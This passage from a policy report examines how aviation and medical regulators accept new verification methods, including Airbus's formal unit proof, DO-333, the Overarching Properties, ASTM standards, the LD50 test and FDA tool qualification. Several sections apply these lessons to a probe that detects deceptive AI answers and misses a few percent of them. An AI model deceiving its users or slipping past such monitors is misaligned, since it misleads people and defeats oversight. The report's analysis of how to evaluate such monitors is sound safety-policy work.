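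The proof has two weak points. One is the precondition. If a broken sensor reported a position of 32,767 to a computer that uses 16-bit integers, `p + 5` would be too large to store, and the proof would not apply. The other is the contract. If the engineer had required only that the result be within 5 of `p`, a function that always returned `p` would satisfy the contract, but the control surface would never move.

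### From experiment to standard

*Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999) described an industrial experiment with Caveat, a tool for proving properties of C programs. It concluded that proof could significantly reduce the effort of meeting DO-178B's objectives, an effort that went mostly into testing.

According to *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, the 1992 text of DO-178B briefly mentioned formal methods as a possible alternative. But it provided only for tests to check executable code against its specifications.

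Airbus began moving formal tools from research to its software teams in 2001 and has used one of them, Caveat, in development since 2002. Airbus calls the technique *unit proof* because it replaces unit tests. An engineer writes the low-level specifications as contracts during design, a programmer writes the code, and the tool tries to prove that each function meets its contract. Airbus used unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

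Because unit proof departed from DO-178B, Airbus needed the authorities' agreement to use it as an alternative method. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides, notes that persuading them was apparently not trivial. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues describe the main difficulty in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. A proof covers every input for the property in question, but the code may also do things that no property describes. Airbus therefore had to use both formal proof and reviews to argue that its set of properties was complete.

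Meanwhile, a joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee worked from 2005 to 2011 to update DO-178B. It produced DO-178C and several supplements, including DO-333 on formal methods. The trade publication Military Embedded Systems reports that DO-333 documents the A380 case. The FAA recognized DO-178C and DO-333 in July 2013, 14 years after the published experiment. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts them too.

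The authorities accepted unit proof on a specific project long before a general standard existed, and the committee could draw on that experience. But the standard did not make formal methods easy to adopt. NASA expected applicants and authorities to need more guidance, so in 2012 it commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins, which is described in NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*.

### What an applicant has to show

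Brown and colleagues, who belonged to the subgroup that drafted DO-333, give three conditions for any formal method that earns credit:

1. Its notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
2. The method must be *sound*, which means that it never reports a property as true when the property may be false.
3. The applicant must describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of values that a sensor can produce.

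A sound tool may raise false alarms, but it must never miss a violation of the property it checks. The deception probe from the first section would not qualify as sound, since it misses 1 to 5% of deceptive answers even in test scenarios. The probe can still be useful, but a regulator would need a different reason to give it credit than the one aviation authorities have for giving credit to proof.

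The applicant must also account for the compiler, because unit proof covers source code but the aircraft runs executable code. A faulty compiler could introduce an error after the proof, so Airbus analyzes the compiler's output to check that the proved properties still hold.

Structural coverage needed more thought. A proof does not run the code, so there is no coverage to measure. The committee went back to the reasons for measuring coverage and, as Moy and Ledinot explain, put four activities in its place:

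- **Complete coverage of each specification.** The applicant proves each one fully and verifies all the assumptions behind the proof.
- **A complete set of specifications.** They must give a required output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output. The weak contract above would fail this check.
- **No unintended data flow.** The source code must not make an output depend on an input that should not affect it.
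- **No extraneous code.** The applicant must look for code that corresponds to no specification, using reviews or analysis other than formal analysis.

Under the draft guidance that Brown and colleagues describe, an applicant who can't show that the specifications are complete must fall back on structural coverage analysis. This seems a sensible way to treat a new method, because no proof could have passed if the authorities had insisted on a coverage percentage, but dropping the measurement altogether would have meant that nobody looked for missing specifications.

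### Qualifying the tool

The applicant also has to qualify the proof tool. Under DO-178B this means showing that the tool does what it should under normal operating conditions. Souyris and colleagues write that engineers do this by running the tool on a set of representative cases and checking that it gives the expected results. Airbus qualified Caveat and two other analysis tools this way.

DO-178C has five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. The level depends on how critical the aircraft software is and what harm a faulty tool could do:

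| Possible effect of a faulty tool | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and the company relies on its results to leave out other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The second and third rows can apply to the same tool. For Level A and B software, a company must qualify a tool more thoroughly if it wants to use the results to skip additional work. So the evidence required for a tool depends partly on how much credit the company wants from it. If the tool or its operating environment changes, the FAA asks for an analysis of the change before the company keeps relying on the tool.

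Approved practices can stay in use for a long time under this system. The FAA still lets companies use DO-178B processes for new software under certain conditions. If those processes include formal methods, the FAA must already have accepted them on an earlier project, for example through an issue paper. Reusing approved processes spares Airbus and others from repeating old negotiations, but it also lets companies keep methods from the 1990s. The standards are also slow to change. EUROCAE's *WG-117*, the web page of the committee now updating them, lists June 2029 as the target for new tool qualification guidance, more than 17 years after the current version.

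### What proof does not replace

According to Brown and colleagues, testing will always be mandatory and remain the primary way to verify executable code. Unit proof replaces tests of individual functions against their low-level specifications. Airbus still writes its high-level specifications in ordinary language, so it uses tests to check that the functions work together, that the timing is right and that the software works with the hardware.

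Some mistakes also arise from how functions interact. One function may call another on a wrong assumption about what it does, even though both meet their own contracts. Souyris and colleagues were developing proofs of larger groups of functions to find such mistakes, but at the time of their paper no cost-effective technique could do this for a whole avionics program.

They give another reason not to cut tests too far. A new aircraft often has both new flight control computers and new software, and testing the software on the real computer reveals faults in the hardware, which a proof about source code cannot do. A regulator that replaces an old test may therefore lose benefits that nobody listed among the test's purposes.

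Proof also does not show that the specifications describe what the aircraft needs. If the control surface in the example should move only a quarter of a degree at a time, but the specification allowed larger movements, the proof would still succeed. Moy and Ledinot observe that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the specifications rather than the code.

Whether proof saves money depends on how often a company repeats it. Airbus found that unit proof took less effort than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier. Dassault experimented with formal methods to check how flight control software for its Falcon business jets responds to abnormal inputs. Setting up the analysis took an expert about a month, and it then saved about a month of work per software release, so a single release would only have made up for the setup time. Dassault was also automating checks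 that engineers had done by hand, not replacing tests, so its experience is weak evidence of how much testing a proof can replace.

### The Overarching Properties

DO-333 covers only formal methods, so any other new method would need its own supplement or negotiation. Finding a substitute for an established step can also be hard, because DO-178C mostly doesn't explain why each step is there. When Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the standard's implicit argument, they had difficulty discerning the reasons that link evidence to conclusions.

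In December 2015 the FAA held a workshop to look for a small set of properties that would be enough to justify approving any system, whatever method its maker had used. A working group from industry and government, with substantial work by NASA, settled on three, called the *Overarching Properties*. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, defines them as follows, with slight changes here in wording:

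- **Intent:** The *defined intended behavior* captures the *desired behavior* correctly and leaves nothing out. The desired behavior is what the stakeholders need from the product, including anything that regulations or the safety assessment demand. The defined intended behavior is the written record of it.
- **Correctness:** The product as built is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior under *foreseeable operating conditions*, which means all known conditions, normal and abnormal.
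- **Innocuity:** If any part of the product goes beyond what the defined intended behavior requires, it has no *unacceptable impact*, meaning that it does not compromise the safety assessment.

For the control surface function, intent means that half a degree is the right limit and that the contract covers every case. Correctness means the code meets the contract, and also requires an answer to the broken sensor problem. Innocuity would matter if, for example, the programmer had reused code with a test mode that this aircraft doesn't need. The unit proof mainly supports correctness.

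The group first tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the three properties. Case studies in 2018 revealed deficiencies in this approach, so the group turned to explicit arguments.

Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, show how to build one for a hypothetical drone. Part of the drone's software uses machine learning to choose maneuvers that avoid collisions, so some of the usual tests and coverage measures don't work well. Each step of the argument has a conclusion, one or more premises that the audience should already believe, and the reasoning that connects them. If the audience may doubt a premise, it becomes the conclusion of a further step. The part about correctness goes roughly like this:

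1. The software possesses correctness, because it is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior, and that behavior accounts for foreseeable operating conditions.
2. It is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior because it meets stated criteria, and both the criteria and the methods of checking them are acceptable.
3. It meets the criteria because the verification report documents this, and the report follows the verification plan.
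4. The new verification method is acceptable because it has properties X and Y, which make it fit for this purpose.

The writer also defines each important term or links it to a specific document, and can list *defeaters*, statements that might make the audience reject a conclusion. The reviewer asks whether the argument's form is proper, whether its premises and reasoning are acceptable, and whether they justify believing the conclusion. For the nail test on the 787 battery, an obvious defeater would have been "unless the installed battery is grounded or gets hotter", though someone at Boeing or the FAA would still have had to think of it.

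Wasson and Holloway leave X and Y blank, because research on machine learning has to supply them. The argument shows where the regulator has to judge the new method, but it offers little help in making that judgment.

### Are the properties too abstract?

Some critics consider the Overarching Properties too abstract to be practical. In their 2025 paper *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets the properties apply to technologies that existing standards don't cover. They say real projects are already using the properties successfully, and point to case studies on an auxiliary power unit, a system that keeps drones inside permitted areas, neural networks (covered in a later section), and several code generators and other tools.

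The case studies answer part of the criticism by showing that engineers can organize arguments around the three properties for quite different systems. But Daw and Holloway do not name a product that an authority approved on this basis, and the argument for the drone system was written after the fact. A harder form of the criticism is that two reviewers could disagree about whether the same argument is good enough. Holloway wrote in 2019 that it was too soon to know whether evaluating such arguments would work in practice, and the case studies don't settle this.

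Daw and Holloway also acknowledge that the Overarching Properties are demanding for regulators. Under an ordinary standard, the company and the authority agree on how to meet existing objectives, but under the Overarching Properties the company must also propose and justify the objectives. This gives a new method a better chance of acceptance, but reviewers must be able to find the flaws in an unfamiliar argument.

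Nobody has proved that the three properties are sufficient, either. Since 2016, supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but still shouldn't fly, and as of 2019 nobody had done so. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence, because the definition of intent includes everything that regulations and the safety assessment require, which leaves little room for one. The difficult part is showing that a real product has the properties.

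### How far authorities have adopted them

Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have published the Overarching Properties as an accepted means of compliance. The FAA has funded much of the work, but Holloway's 2019 document says that it is not official guidance, and Daw and Holloway included a similar disclaimer in 2025. The FAA's 2017 software circular, which was still active in March 2026, recognizes DO-178C and its supplements but does not mention the properties.

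*Overarching Properties*, an undated page from the consultancy Patmos, reports that the FAA wanted to publish these properties as an acceptable means of compliance, while several authorities outside the US were unsure whether they could recognize them. This is a single secondhand source, but such a disagreement would seriously hinder manufacturers, who usually need approval in more than one country.

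Holloway describes the properties as an additional path, and the group never meant them to replace DO-178C. Holloway suggests that a company trying them for the first time could follow an existing standard to show that it has met them. A company with a new method can propose an argument based on the properties, since DO-178C is not the only acceptable means of compliance. But it would have to persuade the authority on its own project, as Airbus did with unit proof.

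## How do consensus standards admit new methods, or shut them out?

A *consensus standard* is a document in which a committee of industry, government and other experts sets out a method. If a regulator accepts the document, any applicant can use the method, which can save each company from negotiating its acceptance separately. But once many companies rely on a standard, its method can be very hard to replace.

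### The small-airplane rules after 2017

Part 23 of the US aviation regulations covers airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum takeoff weight of 19,000 pounds. It used to prescribe many design details that suited the airplanes of the 1950s and 1960s. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), which took effect in August 2017, replaced most of those details with safety outcomes.

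Manufacturers still need detailed criteria, but these now sit outside the rule. Under 14 CFR 23.2010, the FAA's *Accepted means of compliance*, an applicant must use a means of compliance that the agency has accepted, which can be a consensus standard. The main supplier is ASTM International, a private standards organization. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) shows how an ASTM standard gets accepted:

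1. ASTM's committee on general aviation aircraft, with FAA participation, writes or revises a standard.
2. ASTM includes that edition in an umbrella standard, F3264.
3. The FAA compares the standards with 65 sections of Part 23.
4. It publishes a notice that accepts each standard as written or with changes.

A manufacturer then names the standards it will use in its certification plan, and shows that its airplane meets them.

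The FAA can accept only part of a consensus standard. Its *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), which took effect on November 18, accepts many standards unchanged but rewrites parts of others. For example, it rejects ASTM's tables showing which system requirements apply to which airplanes, and leaves that decision to FAA staff. The same ASTM standard has no method for showing that a seaplane is buoyant enough, so the FAA lets applicants use three sections of the old Part 23 instead.

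A manufacturer doesn't have to use ASTM's standards. It can follow the old detailed rules, except on stalls and icing, where the FAA raised the level of safety. It can also propose its own method, which the FAA considers in an issue paper.

### From special condition to means of compliance

Unfamiliar features often needed special conditions under the old Part 23 because a rule about one kind of design rarely fits another, whereas a rule about outcomes can fit more designs. The FAA's proposal of the same title (March 2016) uses fuel systems as an example. The new requirements are broad enough to cover batteries and fuel cells, while under the old ones electric airplanes needed special conditions or exemptions.

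The technical content of a special condition can still be useful. In its July 2022 list of certification issues, the *External Small Airplane All Categories Report*, the FAA told makers of automatic landing systems to include the special condition's requirements in their plans as an accepted means of compliance. The engineering may be the same, but manufacturers are legally bound to meet a special condition, whereas they can propose an alternative to a means of compliance.

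The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) has features at several stages of this process:

| Feature | What exists now | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing in normal use | General outcomes in Part 23 | Agrees on detailed requirements and a means of compliance with the FAA |
| Rechargeable lithium batteries | FAA papers with safety objectives and a method | Cites the papers, or negotiates an issue paper if it wants to deviate |
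| Fuel that engine heat warms beyond the old test temperatures | Two ASTM standards | Uses the standards, which settles the issue |

Since large airplanes still need special conditions for such batteries, the difference comes from the wording of the rules, not from the batteries.

Artificial intelligence software is at the earliest stage. Applicants who use it must coordinate with the FAA and may need an issue paper. ASTM's standards probably won't help them much, because the FAA accepts those standards for traditional airplanes and evaluates novel designs separately. The FAA expects companies will often have to develop the means of compliance for a new technology during a certification project, since standards take time to catch up. The system does much less for the first company with a new method than for the second.

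Turning a requirement into a means of compliance also reduces openness, because the FAA then need not invite public comment on it. Air Tractor, a manufacturer of agricultural airplanes, warned that companies would keep their methods confidential. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, a union, objected to "secret" certification requirements. The FAA replied that it must protect proprietary information and would publish summaries.

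### How the FDA recognizes a standard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal system for medical devices. Under section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 1997, the FDA can recognize all or part of a standard from an established standards organization. Anyone may request recognition, and a 2016 amendment requires the FDA to answer in writing within 60 days and give its reasons.

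A manufacturer that uses a recognized standard can submit a *declaration of conformity*, a signed statement that its device meets the standard. The declaration can replace much of the test data the FDA would otherwise want on that point, although the agency may still ask for the data. The standard is optional, but a manufacturer that departs from it cannot make the declaration and has to submit fuller evidence.

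The FDA can rely more on a manufacturer's declaration of conformity when the standard sets a pass mark as well as describing a test. If the standard describes only the test, the declaration shows that the manufacturer ran it properly, but the FDA still needs the results. A first standard for deception probes would probably describe only the test, because researchers could agree on how to take the measurement long before anyone knew what reading was safe.

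Partial recognition lets the FDA use the sound part of a standard without waiting for the committee to fix the rest. For example, the FDA could recognize a test procedure but not the committee's pass mark. The FDA lists how much of each standard it recognizes in a public database, so manufacturers can see which clauses are excluded.

When a new edition of a standard appears, the FDA usually recognizes both editions for a time and announces when it will stop accepting declarations of conformity to the old one. It recognized the 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the main international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, but accepted declarations to the 2007 edition until December 2022. That gave companies about three years to change their procedures. The FDA can also withdraw recognition altogether, by a notice in the Federal Register, if it finds that a standard is no longer appropriate.

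### How the LD50 test lasted 75 years

The LD50, or median lethal dose, is the dose of a substance that kills half of a group of test animals. The British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan introduced it in 1927 to compare batches of drugs such as digitalis and insulin, which came from plants and animals and varied in strength from batch to batch. Laboratories had often compared batches by the smallest dose that killed an animal, but that dose depended heavily on which animals they used.

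The median is much easier to measure. Suppose the share of animals that die, *p*, rises with the logarithm of the dose along a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. If *n* animals receive a dose and the curve has steepness *β*, the standard error in estimating the corresponding log dose is roughly

1 / (*β*√(*np*(1 − *p*))).

The error is smallest at the dose that kills half the animals. At the dose that kills 1%, it is about five times as large, so a laboratory would need about 25 times as many animals for the same precision. Trevan's choice was a good one for comparing batches of a drug.

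Regulators later used the LD50 in a new context, to classify chemicals by how poisonous a single dose might be to people. The test's main advantage, its precision, mattered little for this purpose. Under the international system for labelling chemicals, for example, substances with an oral LD50 above 50 and up to 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight all belong to the same category, so the label is the same whether the true figure is 120 or 180. Results for the same substance could also differ several-fold between laboratories, and a rat's response is an uncertain guide to a person's.

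In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, made the test an international standard, Test Guideline 401. That year its members also agreed to accept each other's safety data if laboratories had followed OECD guidelines and good laboratory practice. The agreement prevented a lot of duplicate animal testing, but it also made Guideline 401 the safest choice for any company that sold chemicals in several countries.

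Several other things kept the test in use. Laws on labelling and transport set their limits in LD50 values, so a different kind of result was hard to apply even if it was more informative. Toxicologists had decades of LD50 results to compare new substances against. A company selling worldwide had to satisfy its most conservative regulator, so one authority that wanted the old test could keep it in use for everyone.

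Better methods were available long before the test disappeared. In 1984 the British Toxicology Society proposed the fixed dose procedure, in which researchers give animals one of a few set doses and look for clear signs of poisoning instead of counting deaths. In a later trial, 33 laboratories in 11 countries tried it on 20 substances, and the OECD adopted it in 1992. Two more alternatives followed in 1996 and 1998. In one of them, researchers dose animals one at a time and raise or lower the next dose depending on whether the last animal survived. The old test, in the 1987 version of Guideline 401, called for at least 20 animals, while the newer methods often need fewer than ten.

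Guideline 401 stayed valid for ten years after the OECD accepted the first alternative. Companies could then switch to a better method, but they had little reason to until the OECD made two further changes. In December 2001 it revised all three alternatives so that their results fitted the new international labelling categories. A year later it deleted Guideline 401, so new tests under it were no longer guaranteed acceptance abroad.

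Animal welfare groups campaigned against the LD50 test from around 1980, which put pressure on regulators and companies to change. An outdated way of testing AI models might last longer, because it would not visibly harm anyone and so would probably have no such opponents.

The replacement was also incomplete, because the OECD dropped the old procedure but kept the quantity it measured. The one-at-a-time method still estimates an LD50, and the other two sort substances into categories whose limits are LD50 values. Similarly, if an AI rule set a maximum score on a particular probe, every later method would have to produce a result that regulators could convert into that score, even if the score had turned out to be a poor measure of deception.

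### What the old small-airplane rules held back

The FAA blames its own former rules for a similar problem. Part 23 descends from 1930s rules that the FAA describes as performance-based. Over the decades, the agency added specific requirements in response to problems in earlier certification projects and to NTSB recommendations. Each addition may have been sensible, but together they limited the designs and test methods manufacturers could use.

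Crash protection is the FAA's main example. The old rules relied on a *sled test*, which checks how a seat and its restraints behave in a sudden stop, and were based on the seat technology of the 1980s. The NTSB had studied more than 21,000 small-airplane crashes from 1972 to 1981. In over a quarter of the otherwise survivable ones, seats broke loose and people died or were seriously injured. But the NTSB also found crashes in which the seat belt held and the cabin crushed the occupant. Except in some cases where an airplane turns over, the rules had never addressed whether the cabin would leave people enough room to survive.

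Under the new rules, a manufacturer can evaluate the cabin, seats, restraints and airbags as one system, much as carmakers do. It may still use a sled test, but doesn't have to.

A committee that the FAA set up in 2011 to advise on the rewrite reported that the industry generally believed a company could reduce the business risk of certification only by avoiding novel designs and test methods. The committee also reported that approval procedures discouraged simple additions to existing airplanes, such as cockpit weather displays and carbon monoxide detectors, which were optional and unlikely to cause harm if they failed.

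This account is plausible, but the FAA was arguing for its own proposal, and it didn't estimate how many people had died because better equipment came late. In the final rule, the FAA acknowledged that it could not effectively analyze the costs and benefits of letting companies choose their means of compliance. So the FAA's evidence shows how the old rules discouraged new methods, but not how much they reduced safety by doing so.

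### Do large companies control the committees?

Companies that already have a product on the market can afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings, and they have a reason to favor methods that suit their own products. The FAA's advisory committee worried that a standard could favor a few large manufacturers, and that specialists would argue for complicated methods where the FAA would have accepted something simpler.

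Manufacturers made up 23 of the 36 committee participants that the FAA lists. The others included foreign authorities and groups representing pilots and owners, but no group representing passengers. Industry groups associated with the committee then chose ASTM, another participant, to start writing the standards.

Smaller companies objected during public comment. Abbott Aerospace argued that ASTM's standards would in effect be law, because they were the only realistic way to certify an airplane. Kestrel Aircraft, which had been on the advisory committee, opposed giving public guidance to a private organization that would sell it back to the industry.

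The FAA answered that interested companies could afford the standards, that ASTM lets any interested party join its committees, and that applicants could use the old rules or their own methods. These safeguards prevent a committee from shutting out a competitor completely, but they do less to reduce the extra burden of using a different method. The FAA expects manufacturers to be reluctant to bypass a method that several countries accept, unless they have an innovative process or a technology that the standard doesn't cover.

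The FAA's power to overrule ASTM's committee is probably a stronger safeguard, and the agency uses it both to tighten standards and to loosen them. In the 2026 list, the FAA refuses to count descent arrest systems, such as whole-airplane parachutes, toward its requirement on stall behavior. It also finds a points system and some extra safety features in the same ASTM standard unnecessary for airplanes that already meet an earlier accepted test of spin resistance. The advisory committee had feared this sort of needless complication. These examples don't show whether large companies dominate ASTM's committee.

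Even an unbiased committee can be wrong. The NTSB cited a case in which it believed consensus standards had not adequately protected against flutter, a vibration caused by airflow that can break up an airplane. The FAA replied that its own specialists would review each standard. This works only if those specialists can see what the committee missed, and the 787 battery gives reason to doubt that they can.

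### What keeps a method replaceable

A rule that states a required outcome helps new methods only if its wording doesn't keep the old method's assumptions. The FAA's proposed rule on performance data required manufacturers to account for high temperatures, because heat weakens engines that burn fuel. EASA and several industry associations pointed out that batteries may perform worse in the cold. The FAA changed the final rule to cover any temperature within the airplane's operating limits that could reduce its performance.

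Accepting a particular edition of a standard and reviewing it regularly also helps. In May 2025 the FAA accepted F2490-20, ASTM's guide to analyzing an airplane's electrical loads, without changes specific to that guide. In November 2026 it accepted the same edition only with corrections. Applicants must now add data on lithium-ion batteries and can no longer simply assume that night is the worst case. The FAA could require these changes without waiting for ASTM or rewriting Part 23. EASA proposed a similar safeguard for Europe, under which later versions of a standard would count only after EASA had accepted them.

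The FAA's system is weaker at removing old methods. A means of compliance stays acceptable until the agency formally rescinds it, whereas the FDA usually sets an end date for the old edition of a standard when it recognizes a new one. An end date protects better against lock-in because nobody has to prove that the old method has become dangerous. But it requires a usable replacement, which existed when the OECD deleted Guideline 401.

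International agreements can make a method harder to remove. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*, report that the FAA and four other authorities have agreed to share means of compliance, which could spare a manufacturer from proving the same thing five times. But if the authorities come to depend on a shared method, they may all have to agree before any of them can drop it, as happened with the LD50.

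Sometimes a regulator has a good reason to keep a method fixed. The FAA left its detailed rules for cockpit voice and flight data recorders almost unchanged in 2017, although one commenter warned against "locking in old technology" when airplanes might soon transmit recordings by satellite. Accident investigators need consistent data from every kind of airplane, and the FAA judged consistency more important than flexibility. An AI regulator could similarly fix how companies record serious incidents while allowing methods of testing models to change.

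## How does the FDA qualify a method before companies rely on it?

A consensus standard works best for a method that many experts already agree on. For newer methods, the FDA has a procedure called *qualification*, in which it examines a measuring tool once, for one stated use, before companies rely on it. The FDA's decision then applies to everyone who uses the tool in that way, unlike an FAA issue paper, which settles a method for a single applicant.

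The FDA qualifies tools for developing medical devices through its Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT) program, which qualified its first tool in October 2017. The program is based on FDA guidance, which binds neither the agency nor the companies. Drug tools have a separate program, which Congress wrote into law as section 507 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 507 doesn't cover device tools, though some secondary accounts cite it for them.

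### From proposal to public summary

A tool can be a laboratory test, a patient questionnaire, a computer model or a set of reference data. Anyone may submit one, free of charge. The FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023), the current guidance, sets out these steps:

1. The developer sends a proposal that describes the tool and its context of use.
2. The proposal includes a qualification plan, which lists the studies the developer will run and the results that would count as success. The developer doesn't need any data yet.
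3. The FDA decides whether to accept the proposal, with a target of about 90 days, and comments on the plan. It favors tools that could serve many products or that assess new technology with no established test.
4. The developer carries out the plan and submits an evidence package, which compares the tool's performance with the targets.
5. The FDA decides whether the evidence supports the context of use and whether the tool's probable advantages outweigh its limitations. If the tool misses its targets, the FDA can refuse it or recommend a narrower use.
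6. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence, the qualified use and the tool's weaknesses, leaving out proprietary information.

The context of use affects every other part of qualification. It has to state what the tool measures, who uses it and how, at which stage of development, what part the result plays in the FDA's decision, and where the tool stops being reliable. For the deception probe from the first section, it might read: "For comparing how often two versions of the same model deceive users in English test conversations, as a supplement to behavioural evaluations, and not as the sole basis for deciding whether to release a model." A developer would need much stronger evidence to remove that last restriction.

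The FDA distinguishes a biomarker, which is a measurable sign of a bodily process, from the test used to measure it. For example, blood pressure is a biomarker, and the inflatable cuff is the test. The developer must show that the biomarker is informative for the proposed use and that the test measures it accurately. A probe's developer would have to show similar things about the probe and what it measures.

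Once the FDA has qualified a tool, any device manufacturer can cite it, and reviewers should accept it for the qualified use without checking again whether it is suitable. The manufacturer still has to show that its device is safe and effective, and the FDA still weighs all the other evidence. Manufacturers may also use other tools, and the FDA can qualify a competing tool for the same purpose, which gives some protection against lock-in. However, the guidance sets no expiry date for a qualification, though the FDA may re-evaluate one if its basis changes.

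### Apple's heart rhythm feature

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that doctors can treat by ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue. Researchers testing an ablation device may want to know each patient's *burden*, the percentage of time spent in atrial fibrillation. Apple's AFib History feature estimates burden weekly using the Apple Watch's pulse sensor.

The FDA qualified the feature on May 1, 2024, a little over four months after Apple submitted it. Apple could move quickly because it already had the data. The FDA had cleared the feature as a consumer product in June 2022, and the same clinical study supported both decisions.

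According to the FDA's *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification*, the study compared the watch with a patch that records the heart's electrical activity. Among 280 people, the watch overestimated the weekly burden by an average of 0.67 percentage points. Its estimate was within 5 points of the patch's for 93% of them. About 95% of the differences between the two devices should fall between −11.4 and +12.8 points, a range called the *limits of agreement*.

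An ablation trial may need to detect a partial improvement, such as a fall from having atrial fibrillation 60% of the time to 20%, but the study behind these figures had very little data on that range. In a breakdown of 279 of the measurements, 175 came from people with no atrial fibrillation that week and 72 from people who had it more than 95% of the time. A device that could only tell "never" from "always" would do well on both groups. Only 32 measurements fell in between, and six of those were above 33%.

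The watch also did worse in the patients who matter most here, the 36 who had already had an ablation. Their average difference was 1.68 points, with a standard deviation of 6.86. The upper limit of agreement is roughly the average plus two standard deviations, or 1.68 + 2 × 6.86 = 15.4 points, which exceeded the acceptance criterion of 15 set in advance. The FDA noted that the small sample might explain the miss, but also that ablation may make the heartbeat less variable, which could reduce the watch's accuracy.

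The FDA qualified the feature anyway, but only for a *secondary endpoint*, an outcome that adds to a trial's main result and cannot replace it. Researchers can use the watch to compare burden before and after treatment, or between groups of patients, but they can't use it alone to show that an ablation device works. One reason is that the feature does not identify related rhythm disorders, such as atrial flutter, which the FDA usually wants researchers to count as treatment failures. It also misses some short episodes and anything that happens while the watch is charging.

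A company that uses the feature within these limits no longer has to justify collecting weekly estimates from a watch instead of, for example, a single 24-hour recording six months after treatment. It still has to justify its study design and decide how large a reduction in burden would matter to patients.

The FDA expected trials using the watch to produce more data on patients who had had an ablation. This seems reasonable, because a wrong reading alone can't get a device approved. The FDA said it would be useful to run the watch alongside another monitor in these patients, but did not require it. Without such comparisons, trials could collect thousands of readings and provide little evidence of their accuracy.

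### Why so few tools?

As of March 2026, the FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* page listed 21 qualified tools. The FDA has qualified about two and a half a year since October 2017, and never more than four in one year. Eight are questionnaires or similar measures of how patients feel and function, nine are laboratory or computer models, three are biomarker tests, and one is a database of dangerous heart rhythms. The first two were heart failure questionnaires that researchers had used for many years, so early on the program mostly confirmed established methods.

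Jessica Mavadia-Shukla, the program's director, reports in *CDRH Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT) Program* that when there were 17 qualified tools, more than 1,000 submissions to the FDA had cited one. This shows that companies use the tools once they exist, which partly answers the usual criticism that so few tools can't have changed device regulation much. The figure includes requests for early feedback as well as applications to sell a device, and it doesn't show how much other evidence the tools replaced.

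There seems to be a shortage of tools, and incentives probably explain part of it. A company that develops a good test can present it in its own application and keep it from competitors. If it seeks qualification, it does extra work and the FDA announces the tool to the whole industry. A participant in a September 2023 webinar on the guidance asked why a company would seek qualification. Mavadia-Shukla replied that the developer keeps ownership and can sell or license the tool. That is a better incentive for a firm that sells tests than for one that sells devices. AI developers would face the same choice with their own probes, so universities, nonprofits or specialist testing firms may be more likely than they are to seek qualification.

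The FDA has tried to make the process faster. In 2023 it dropped an "incubator" phase and began giving feedback through decision letters instead. It qualified 13 tools in the nearly six years before the change and eight in the two and a half years after. The rate rose slightly, but the numbers are too small to show that the new process was the reason.

The published summaries also cover only tools that passed, so other developers can't learn from them how many failed or why. In a young field such as AI evaluation, summaries of the failures might be at least as useful as summaries of the successes.

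### How much proof does a computer model need?

Most computer models reach the FDA as part of a company's own application, without being qualified first. To decide how much proof a model needs, companies can use V&V 40, a verification and validation standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018.

The company first writes down the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use. It then rates the model's risk based on two factors. *Model influence* is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious the harm could be if the answer is wrong. The higher the risk, the stronger the proof must be.

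Suppose a company makes a metal hip implant in 12 sizes and has to show that it won't crack under years of walking. In one plan, the company uses a computer model to find the size with the highest stress, then tests that size in a machine that loads it millions of times. In another, the model replaces the machine test. The possible harm is the same in both, since a broken implant means more surgery. But the model has much more influence in the second plan, because no physical test would reveal its mistakes. In this report's terms, influence is the amount of credit the company wants for the model.

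The company then sets goals for 13 factors, which fall into three groups:

| Group | What the company has to show | In the hip example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The software solves its equations correctly | A finer calculation grid gives nearly the same stresses |
| Validation | The model's results match real measurements | Predicted strains match those on an implant in a test rig |
| Applicability | The measurements are relevant to the context of use | The test rig loads the implant in the way that walking does |

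Applicability is the easiest to overlook. Boeing's nail test on the 787 battery, though a physical test, failed on this point.

In November 2023 the FDA issued its own guidance on the credibility of computer models in device applications, which builds on V&V 40. The guidance accepts more kinds of evidence, including data from earlier clinical trials, and encourages companies to discuss their plans with the agency before collecting the evidence. Neither document has a formula that turns a risk rating into a required accuracy. The company proposes and defends the goals, so reviewers may disagree, as they may about the Overarching Properties.

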